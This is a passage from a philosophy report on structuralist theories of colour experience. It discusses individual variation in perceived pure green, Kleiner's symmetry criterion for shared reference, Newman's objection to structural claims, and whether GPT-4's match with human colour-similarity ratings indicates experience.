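For a structuralist, though, a change to one colour affects all the others, because each is related to it. Taken strictly, this means that two people whose structures differ anywhere have no colour experience in common. People with typical vision do differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment on 50 people in which the light that looked pure green varied from 490 to 520 nanometres. Light 15 nanometres from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. Structuralists must therefore either accept that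 hardly any two people share a colour experience or allow experiences to be more or less alike.

Block used these differences as a real example of "shifted" colour experience. Label-free matching could easily miss them, because a small shift would pair colours with near neighbours and look much like errors from noise.

Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical theories of consciousness, argues that people can refer to an aspect of experience across persons only if every symmetry of the structure leaves that aspect unchanged. If a symmetry exchanges two experiences, no description of their relations distinguishes them.

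We can apply this to Palmer's group of four transformations, treating them as exact symmetries. They carry pure red only to itself or pure green, so two people could refer to "one of the red-green pair" but not to red alone. Orange is even less definite, because they can carry it to itself, yellow-green, purple or blue-green. All four leave middle grey in place, so no other colour shares its position in the structure. Two people could also agree that two particular colours are opposites, because every symmetry preserves that relation.

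One response is that people can refer to experiences by their causes. "The experience you have when you look at a ripe tomato" picks out one experience, however symmetrical colour space is. But this phrase identifies the experience without describing it, and it would pick out a different quality in an inverted person. Kleiner's criterion limits what people can convey through shared relations, so it is compatible with other ways of referring. It also differs from Palmer's constraint. If colour space had no symmetries, every colour would meet Kleiner's criterion, but different people could still have different experiences at the same position in the space.

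### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem for structuralism in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that we learn very little from a claim about structure alone, because any collection with the right number of members has a relation with that structure.

We can name four coins Red, Orange, Green and Blue, then assign the number 1 to the pair Red and Orange, 6 to Red and Green, and so on, copying Anna's dissimilarity matrix from the beginning of this report. The coins now have the same structure as Anna's colour judgments, but we learn nothing about the coins from this, because any four objects would have worked. Likewise, for any 93 objects, some relation among them has the structure of people's ratings of 93 colours. If "having the same structure" means only that such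 a relation exists, then we learn from it only how many objects there are.

The usual reply is to say which relation we mean. If we measure the distances between the coins in centimetres, they will probably not match Anna's ratings. Investigators studying label-free matching specify the relation when they choose a measure of dissimilarity before looking for a match. The match can then fail, as it did between people and LAB. The objection regains some force if investigators try many layers and measures until one fits, because a match is then easier to find and provides weaker evidence.

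This reply answers the objection to the experiments, but it makes structuralism harder to state. Structuralists have to say what makes a relation one of experienced similarity, rather than one defined by numbers that someone has assigned to coins. If they say that the person feels the similarity, their theory includes something besides structure. If they say that the relation has a certain causal role in the person's judgments, structuralism becomes a kind of functionalism, and the inversion arguments against functionalism apply to it too.

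The match between GPT-4 and people is not trivial in Newman's sense, because the relation, rated similarity, was specified in advance. But a system can rate similarity without experiencing anything, as Palmer's colour zombie would. The match is therefore not evidence of experience, as Allen also points out. Structuralists can accept this if they hold that relations determine which colour a conscious being experiences but not whether a system is conscious.
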